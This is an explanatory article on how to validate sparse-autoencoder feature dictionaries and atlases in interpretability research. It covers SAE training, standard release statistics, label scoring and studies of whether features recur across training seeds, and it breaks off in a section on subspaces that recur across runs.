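# Validating feature dictionaries and other interpretability outputs: which checks to run and whether to publish them

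## What a feature dictionary is and what it claims

A feature dictionary is a long list of directions in a neural network's internal activity. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as a place name or a type of programming error. Most dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activity of the first. A dictionary becomes a feature atlas when a team gives each direction a short label, adds example inputs and puts the result online for browsing. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs.

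### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is, loosely, a neuron. The obvious way to interpret the list is to look at one neuron at a time and find what raises its activation.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and influences the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. This can work because most features are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition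 in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two features share a single number. One feature adds 1 to the number and the other subtracts 1. A positive value means the first feature is present, a negative value means the second is, and the code fails only when both appear together and cancel. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, they cancel on one token in ten thousand.

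Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. If two features have directions at right angles to each other, but those directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though there are no more features than neurons. In both cases, the remedy is to look for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons.

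That remedy assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. The assumption is built into an SAE, so it will return a sum of directions whether or not the model is organised that way.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

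The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $h$, with one entry per feature. The decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation of $x$, written $\hat{x}$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, write the basic design as

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on with some positive strength. Each row of $W_E$ is one feature's encoder direction, which governs when the feature is active. Each column of $W_D$ is its decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

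$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researchers choose; a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active features, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training cannot use it to adjust the SAE's weights. They also usually fix the length of each decoder column at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column, without becoming any sparser.

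Meaning appears nowhere in this formula. The only pressure is to rebuild activations from few pieces, and readable features are a hoped-for by-product.

The L1 penalty also lowers the strength of features that are clearly present, a side effect called shrinkage. The main variants differ in how they achieve sparsity.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the original design, as above.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest entries for each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.
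- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that some tokens can use more features than others; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes any entry below a threshold that the SAE learns for each feature, and trains on the count of active features directly by approximating the missing slope.

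The researchers also choose how many features the dictionary will have. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million. These figures describe the SAE, and many entries may overlap, so a dictionary with 16 million entries is not evidence that GPT-4 has 16 million features.

### From dictionary to atlas

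After training, a feature is a pair of vectors with no label. To find out what it might represent, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE and record the passages on which each feature is most active. They then ask a language model what these passages have in common and use its answer as the label. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for example, the researchers showed GPT-5 the 15 responses that activated each feature most strongly and asked for shared characteristics or stylistic patterns.

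Many teams then score the label. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues adopt, the language model that wrote the label also tests it. The model receives the label and a set of test passages, some of which activate the feature at various strengths and others of which are random. It predicts which passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the score.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a collection of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. The release includes the weights, results on standard metrics and an interactive demo on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature dictionaries. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

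*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 Gemma Scope features, placing similar ones close together. A large part of the map concerns programming, which the team attributes to the training data. The map is attractive and easy to search, but a language model wrote both the cluster names and the feature labels, and visitors have to go through both before they reach any activations.

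### The statistics that come with a release

Four numbers usually accompany a dictionary. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of the crudest possible guess, which is to answer every time with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on the average.

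Papers measure sparsity by $L_0$, the number of active features per token. It indicates how many features a reader would have to look at to account for one token.

Dead features are dictionary entries that never activate over a large sample, commonly 10 million tokens. Their share measures wasted capacity. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead features without countermeasures, and 7% in their 16-million-feature dictionary with them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported about 65% dead features in the largest dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It also reported fewer than 300 active features per token and at least 65% explained variance.

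Loss recovered moves from the activations to the model's behaviour. The team replaces the activation with its reconstruction while the model is running, then measures how well the model still predicts the next token. With $H$ for the prediction loss (lower is better), the formula is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the original model, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the dictionary recovers 98% of the loss.

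Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure because it is compared with setting a whole layer's activation to zero, which badly damages the model. Gao and colleagues report that their GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some teams use the average activation instead of zero, which changes the denominator, so percentages from different releases may not be comparable.

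### What one atlas entry claims

Suppose an atlas page for feature 4,117 has the label "legal citations", a label score of 0.86, and twenty passages from court judgments with the case references highlighted. The dictionary as a whole explains 90% of the variance. A reader who trusts this page accepts five different claims.

1. The feature would be found again. If the team trained the SAE once more with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run, the new dictionary would also have a feature for legal citations. It would not have, say, one feature for American court reports and another for statute numbers.
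2. The label is right about the inputs. The feature is active on legal citations and inactive elsewhere. Perhaps it really responds to any abbreviation followed by numbers, in which case Bible verses activate it too.
3. The label is right about the outputs. Amplifying the feature makes the model produce citations, and removing it makes the model worse at them. A feature could be active on every citation and do nothing except help to predict the closing bracket.
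4. The finding reflects what the model learned. Citations look unlike ordinary prose, and a method might separate them from other text even inside a network with random weights. The page would then describe the text and not the model.
5. Another team could confirm all of this from what the publishers have released.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, test separately whether a concept is present when its feature is active and whether changing the feature changes behaviour. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that the feature can be read from the activations, and the highest is that it is part of an explanation that predicts new behaviour. On their scale, loss recovered is evidence only for functional substitution, the claim that the reconstruction can replace the activation without much harm.

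The 90% doesn't support either of the two claims about the label. Neither the SAE's training nor any of the four statistics uses labels, so changing "legal citations" to "cake recipes" would affect none of them. The label score does depend on the label, but it can be high even when the label is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method still gave a high score to an explanation that covered every instance of "stop".

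Explained variance is also a poor guide to what the model uses, because a dictionary can score well by covering whatever varies most. Shi and colleagues cite a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which a standard SAE used 593 features for a single high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used 2. After the first token of a text, replacing that direction's value with one from another input barely changed the output. Loss recovered is a better guide because it measures behaviour, but it averages over all features and tokens, so a feature for something as rare as legal citations could be useless without moving the average.

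It is hard to test whether an SAE has found the right directions in a real model, because nobody knows what those directions are. With artificial data, researchers can choose the directions themselves. In an experiment from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), summarised by Shi and colleagues, the team generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (identical directions score 1). TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. The artificial directions were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text. Still, the test shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly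 well without having found the correct features.

Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would hold a separate entry for each activation vector, so a reader would learn nothing about the model from it. Finite dictionaries have a milder version of this problem, since SAEs whose decoder directions stay close to their random starting points can reconstruct about as well as fully trained ones.

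The loss is also the same for any two dictionaries with the same error and the same penalty, so a second training run can settle on different features. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs with the same design and data but different seeds can learn different features. A second team could download the dictionary that contains feature 4,117, recompute the explained variance and get exactly 90%. That would confirm the calculation, but it wouldn't show whether a dictionary the team trained itself would contain a feature for legal citations.

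## Seed agreement: measuring whether two training runs find the same features

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so a second team can't find feature 4,117 in its own dictionary by looking up the same number. Entry 4,117 of the new dictionary might respond to cake recipes, while the feature for legal citations is at entry 12,050. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that reordering the rows of an SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way gives an SAE with the same features that computes the same function. An entry-by-entry comparison of the two would still find almost nothing in common. Researchers therefore have to decide which features of two runs match, if any, before they can compare them, and the matching method affects the result.

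### Ways to pair and score features

The usual measures all rest on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The simplest one looks up nearest neighbours. For each feature $a_i$ in run A, it takes the highest cosine with any feature $b_j$ in run B, then averages over the $n$ features of run A:

$$\text{mean maximum cosine}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

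This is easy to compute, but several features in run A can have the same nearest neighbour in run B.

One-to-one matching rules that out by giving every feature in run A a different partner in run B. The best matching has the highest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds it without trying every possible matching, in a number of steps that grows with $n^3$ for $n$ features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 features took a few hours on a multi-core processor. Training the second dictionary takes longer, up to two days on one high-end graphics processor.

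Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average cosine of the decoder directions after one-to-one matching, ignoring minus signs:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. With more than two runs, they average the score over every pair of runs.

Paulo and Belrose count shared features instead of averaging cosines. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

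A hypothetical example shows how far these measures can diverge. Run A has two features for legal references, $a_1$ for court reports and $a_2$ for statute numbers. Run B covers both with a single feature, $b_1$. The decoder cosines are as follows.

| | $b_1$: legal citations | $b_2$: closing brackets | $b_3$: percent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$: court reports | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$: statute numbers | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
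| $a_3$: percent signs | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The nearest neighbour of both $a_1$ and $a_2$ is $b_1$, so the mean maximum cosine from A to B is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.90, and all three features exceed 0.7. In a one-to-one matching, only one of $a_1$ and $a_2$ can be paired with $b_1$. The best total comes from pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$, which gives a mean of (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.75, with two of the three features above 0.7. The mean maximum cosine from B to A is also 0.75, because nothing in run A resembles the closing-bracket feature. Now suppose that the encoder matching produces the same pairs, with cosines of 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60. Only $a_1$ then passes Paulo and Belrose's rule, so the two runs agree at 33% by that measure, compared with 90% and 75% by the two mean cosines.

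In Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbours, so choosing between nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching made little difference. That isn't always so. For *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. In one configuration, 48% of features had a decoder neighbour with similarity above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% passed the shared-feature rule. The rule adds the one-to-one and encoder requirements together, so the comparison doesn't show which removed more features.

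### Most features fail to reappear

Paulo and Belrose reported their main figures in a 2025 preprint, and the conference version appeared under the same title at ICLR 2026. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth-layer feedforward network in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each run processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Two runs shared 42% of their features.

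The cosines fell into two groups, close matches and nearly unrelated pairs. The average cosine was 0.72 for features that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and 0.33 for those that had different partners. This split gives the threshold of 0.7 some basis in the data, although moving the threshold would still change the 42%.

In the largest model Paulo and Belrose tested, Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. On Pythia, they trained nine SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that keeps falling towards zero. This suggests that a few more runs would not produce counterparts for the remaining features, but it is an extrapolation from nine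 runs on one small model.

They then varied the training recipe. Larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds, and so did dictionaries with more active features per token. Longer training increased agreement. Agreement was similar across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

These trends are evidence against feature absorption as the explanation for disagreement between seeds. In absorption, a specific feature such as "lion" activates in place of a general one such as "starts with L" on some inputs. Absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active features, whereas disagreement between seeds shrinks in both cases. Paulo and Belrose suggest instead that runs settle in different local optima of the training loss, which has many. TopK may aggravate this because its cut-off is abrupt. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did agree more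 across seeds than TopK SAEs, as did gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features recurred on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the features without partners are just noise, which would be a defence of the dictionaries. They had Llama 3.1 70B label every feature in two runs and then score each label on 100 activating and 100 other passages. The average accuracy was 0.72, against 0.5 for guessing. Features that recurred in more runs had better scores on average, but many features that appeared in a single run also scored well.

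One feature, labelled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a label score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a label about characters embedded within longer words. Another feature, for abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, scored 0.85, and its partner responded to punctuation marks. Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs for the contrast, so the examples show that such features exist, but not that they are common. Even so, feature 4,117's label score of 0.86 would not guarantee that a second run contains it. A single dictionary also probably lacks interpretable features that another seed would have found.

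Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete and universal list of the features the model uses.

### The case for attainable consistency

Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. They argue that runs can agree well if researchers choose a suitable design and settings, and that papers should report agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They support their argument with theory, a test on artificial data and results from two language models.

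The theory asks when data could have come from only one dictionary. Write $h$ for a code, the list of feature strengths for one token, and suppose that at most $k$ entries are non-zero. A decoder $W_D$ satisfies the spark condition if no two different codes of this kind produce the same activation:

$$W_D h = W_D h' \;\Rightarrow\; h = h'$$

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2015). If the data are built from a sufficiently varied set of codes, any two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and reproduce the data exactly with $k$ active features are identical apart from the order and scaling of their columns.

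They connect this to TopK SAEs through a round-trip test, in which decoding any allowed code and encoding the result should return the original code. An SAE that passes must satisfy the spark condition, because if two codes gave the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them and the other would fail the test. The argument suits TopK SAEs better than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty because TopK fixes the number of active features.

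Real dictionaries meet these conditions only loosely. They never reconstruct activations exactly, and nobody can check whether the data contain the required variety of codes. For $n$ features, the theorem uses a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes. With 16,384 features and $k = 20$, that is more than $10^{130}$ codes, whereas Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. The theorem's conditions are sufficient, though, so runs can agree without meeting them. Song and colleagues treat high scores on real activations as empirical evidence, not a guarantee.

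The artificial data were activations built from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, three active at a time, and each SAE had exactly 16 features. The average matched cosine with the true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. The theorem's set would contain 940,800 codes in this setting, but 50,000 data points were enough for TopK. Agreement between runs also rose and fell with recovery of the true directions, which supports using PW-MCC when the true directions are unknown.

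Agreement between runs tracked the match with the truth less closely when the dictionary was the wrong size. With 160 features for 80 true directions, the match with the truth was 0.95, but the agreement between runs was only 0.77. A dictionary that is too large holds several near-copies of a true direction, and different runs end up with different copies. With 80 features for 800 true directions, the match fell to 0.75 and the agreement to 0.60. Low agreement can therefore mean that the dictionary is either too large or too small.

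For language models, Song and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They used 16,384 features and three seeds for Pythia 160M, and 65,536 features and two seeds for Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the PW-MCC for five of the seven designs.

| SAE design | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
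| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Common features agree across runs much more than rare ones, which these averages hide. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia, the 33 most frequently active features had an average cosine of 0.96 with their partners, while the 127 rarest averaged 0.51. A possible reason, based on artificial data, is that an undersized SAE gives more than their share of entries to groups of true directions that occur more often. In one experiment, a group that appeared twice as often received about two and a half times as many entries. A rare concept may get no entry of its own, or a different one in each run. A good overall score is therefore least informative about the features someone would need to study unusual behaviour.

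Song and colleagues also checked whether matched features with higher cosine similarity have more similar meanings. GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each feature of a matched pair and then rated the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

### Why 42% and 0.82 can both be right

Some of the gap arises because the results use different measures. A PW-MCC of 0.80 is an average cosine, not the share of features that recur. If a third of the features match perfectly and the rest fall just under the 0.7 threshold, the average is still about 0.80 but only a third pass, whereas all of them pass if every feature reaches 0.80. PW-MCC also ignores the encoder, which Paulo and Belrose require to match too.

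The runs themselves must differ too. Paulo and Belrose's average cosine was 0.72 in the better of their two groups, so the average over their whole dictionary must be lower than that, and well below 0.82. In Song and colleagues' TopK comparison, 83% of the matched pairs had a decoder cosine of at least 0.58. That test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's, but 83% is far above 42%.

The most important difference is probably how each team chose its settings. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their figures show what tuning for agreement can achieve. A dictionary tuned for reconstruction could score lower. Their Pythia dictionaries also had half as many features as Paulo and Belrose's and came from a different part of the model. Neither dictionary size nor training length can be the whole explanation. The Gemma dictionaries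 were twice as large as Paulo and Belrose's and still scored 0.79, and Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, which by their own results should have raised agreement.

Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU with an L1 penalty, but Song and colleagues found the reverse on both models. Dead and rarely active features lowered the L1 scores in Song and colleagues' runs. On Pythia, their best L1 setting was the strongest penalty they tried and their best TopK setting was the smallest $k$, so a stronger penalty or a smaller $k$ might have done better. There is no good reason to call either design more stable until someone trains both on the same model, at matched size and sparsity, and scores them with both measures.

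### Penalising large weights

If many dictionaries fit the data about equally well, an extra preference during training might steer different runs towards the same one. In work first posted in March 2026, Jedryszek and Crook added L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on the sum of squared weights. When each decoder column has a fixed length of one, as is usual, the penalty affects only the encoder.

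They tested the penalty on TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M with three seeds. Fewer than 2% of features passed Paulo and Belrose's shared-feature rule without the penalty, compared with about 35% of live features with it. The penalty also raised the mean maximum cosine from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

However, the penalty killed about 90% of the dictionary. In the setting with 40 active features per token, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. The share of features that recur rose from 2% to 35%, but their number may have less than doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn much the same ones, but they did not test this.

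The surviving features seemed easier to use. When Jedryszek and Crook amplified a feature during text generation, the text changed as expected in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without, as rated by an AI judge. But the 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised dictionary because they had no valid label. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8%.

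PW-MCC can't exceed the mean maximum cosine when both ignore the cosine's sign, because a feature's assigned partner can't be closer than its nearest neighbour. The unpenalised TopK dictionaries would therefore have a PW-MCC of at most 0.32. This is puzzling because Song and colleagues reported 0.82 for TopK dictionaries of the same size, also from the residual stream of a Pythia model. The model size, layer and sparsity differed, but neither paper tests which of these could explain such a large gap.

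### Agreement by chance

Each feature has thousands of possible matches in the other run's dictionary, so the best one will look somewhat similar even if all of them are random. For $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the highest cosine with a given direction is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n / d}$ when $d$ is large. It rises slowly with the size of the dictionary and falls as the activations have more dimensions.

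A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) measured this baseline in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*. They studied a network that designs molecules step by step from known reactions and purchasable ingredients. The network represents each molecule as 256 numbers, and they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 1,024 features on 32,054 molecules, using five seeds. Training was stable by the usual statistics, with a normalised reconstruction error of 0.0015 and a spread across seeds of only 0.00009. Individual runs contained clear features, including separate ones for iodine, chlorine, bromine and fluorine.

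The mean best-match cosine between runs was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for dictionaries of random directions, so chance could account for almost all of the score. Without the random baseline, a reader might have mistaken 0.237 for weak but real agreement.

The average also hid a small set of features that did recur. In these dictionaries, 0.97% of features, or about ten, had a match above 0.7, while no random pair reached 0.5. A S and colleagues restrict their claims about individual features to this set. The result comes from a small dataset and a single network, so it is weak evidence of how often language-model dictionaries do this badly.

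Chance matters most when there are few dimensions. In the eight dimensions of Song and colleagues' artificial test, the nearest of 16 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of nearly 0.7, ignoring sign. One-to-one matching would lower that somewhat, so the standard SAE's score of 0.63 may be no better than chance, though TopK's 0.97 is clearly above it. This problem doesn't affect their language-model scores, because the formula gives a chance level of only about 0.16 for their Pythia dictionaries and 0.10 for Gemma.

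Random directions are still an easy baseline to beat. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the features in any two dictionaries trained on them will tend to point towards those directions. A stricter baseline would draw random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

### What a seed-agreement figure must state

A seed-agreement percentage should be reported with its measure, threshold and denominator. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise A S and colleagues' figure from 0.97% to 2.71%. If the denominator counts only live features, the percentage can rise simply because other features died.

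How much the number of runs matters depends on the measure. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a stable average over pairs of runs. But the share of features unique to one run falls with every run added, so it can't be interpreted without the number of runs. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs, it fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine.

Readers also need to know what else changed between the runs and what stayed fixed. Paulo and Belrose kept the data order the same, and a new order might reduce agreement further. Agreement between dictionaries that started from the same seed, as those in Gemma Scope did, is not independent confirmation.

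Paulo and Belrose's main result is that two TopK runs on Pythia 160M, with different starting weights but the same data in the same order, shared 42% of all 32,768 features. A feature counts as shared if the one-to-one encoder and decoder matchings both pair it with the same feature in the other run, with both cosines at least 0.7. The chance level, added here for comparison, would be a cosine of about 0.16 for the best match among random directions.

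## What agreement and disagreement between runs show

Low seed agreement does not prove that a feature isn't real. "Real" here means that the model represents something along that direction, whether or not an SAE picks it out. The conclusion that a feature isn't real would follow from two premises, that a second training run would find the feature if it were real and that the second run did not find it, but both are weaker than they look. The claim that two features which match across runs must be the same feature is also weaker than it looks.

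### How often a feature comes back

If a second run doesn't find a feature, that is only one trial. Comparing two dictionaries can't distinguish a feature that appears in three runs out of four but is missing from the second dictionary from one that never comes back. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, which gave them 95 trials per feature instead of one. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. All the runs saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

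One run served as the anchor. For each anchor feature $a_i$, they looked for its nearest neighbour in each of the other runs and counted the feature as present if the decoder cosine was at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability is the share of runs that contain it:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right]$$

Here $b_j^{(k)}$ is feature $j$ of run $k$, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature counts as stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (at most four runs). 52.2% of the features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. A second table in the paper gives 44.7% and 8.0% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

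The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a typical second run lacks a match for a quarter of the features. Unstable features account for at most 9.8 percentage points of that 25%. The rest, at least three-fifths of the missing features, reappear in more than 5% of runs and were absent from the second run by chance.

The average of 0.75 is well above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. Nearest-neighbour matching doesn't explain the gap, because one-to-one matching gave them almost the same matched features.

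Their experiment also bears on whether TopK or ReLU with an L1 penalty is more stable, where earlier results conflict. They trained both on the same layer, at the same dictionary size and with about the same number of active features. With the L1 penalty, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, which supports Paulo and Belrose's side, at least by this measure. But the L1 dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK dictionary. Among the TopK dictionaries, cutting the active features from 80 to 32 per token lowered the unstable share from 11.8% to 5.3% and the explained variance from 90% to 86%. A team can therefore get more agreement between runs by accepting a worse fit. JumpReLU is a partial exception. It explained 90% of the variance with 3.8% unstable features, although it used 93 active features per token.

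More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The share also varied between models, from 0.5% in one Gemma 2 2B dictionary to 46.8% in a Pythia 160M dictionary with 65,536 features.

### What the unstable features do

The argument's conclusion could still be right about the unstable tenth if those features were just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much they matter by masking features, which means setting them to zero. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one. Masking the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised GPT-2's prediction loss only modestly when the model ran on the masked reconstruction. Masking a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. Rarity alone can't explain this,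 because stable features are active only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones.

Like loss recovered, however, this result is an average over ordinary text, so it could miss a feature that is active on only one token in 550 but matters a great deal on those tokens.

Stable and unstable features also have different kinds of labels. Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B write and score the labels, then compared the wording of those that scored above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature had a label about the substring "Tor" at the start of words, and a typical stable one had a label about "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given 100 labels sorted into the two groups, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones with 88%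 accuracy from the text alone.

A feature for words that start with "Tor" can be real even if it is dull, because a model that receives words in pieces needs some record of which pieces it has received. Legal citations are more of a concern. They are rare and have a distinctive surface form, so a feature like 4,117 could easily fall into the unstable group.

### Same plane, different axes

The first premise, that a second run would find any real feature, fails when several sets of directions describe the same thing equally well. Suppose a model stores the time of day as an angle in a plane, like the hand of a 24-hour clock with midnight at 0°. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point in the plane. Run A might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, which correspond to midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., while Run B learns directions at 60°,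 180° and 300°, which correspond to 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m.

Now take 2 a.m., which is at 30°. The two runs rebuild it as follows.

- Run A: 1.15 × midnight + 0.58 × 8 a.m.
- Run B: 1.15 × 4 a.m. + 0.58 × 8 p.m.

Both sums are exact, use two features, and have the same L1 penalty. If all hours are equally common in the data, the two runs have the same training loss. Yet every direction in run A is at least 60° from every direction in run B, so no cosine exceeds 0.5 and all six features fail the 0.7 threshold. Calling the midnight feature unreal would be only partly right, because the model has no special axis at midnight but does represent the time of day, in a plane that both runs found.

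Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They measured the effective rank of each group of features, roughly the number of dimensions that the decoder directions fill. Unstable features filled 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. They then checked whether this region recurs. With $P^{(a)}$ for the projection onto the main directions of run $a$'s unstable features, and $X^{(s)}$ for the matrix of run $s$'s unstable features, the share that carries over is

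$$\frac{\|P^{(a)} X^{(s)}\|_F^2}{\|X^{(s)}\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all entries. The main directions from one run captured another run's unstable features nearly as well as its own.

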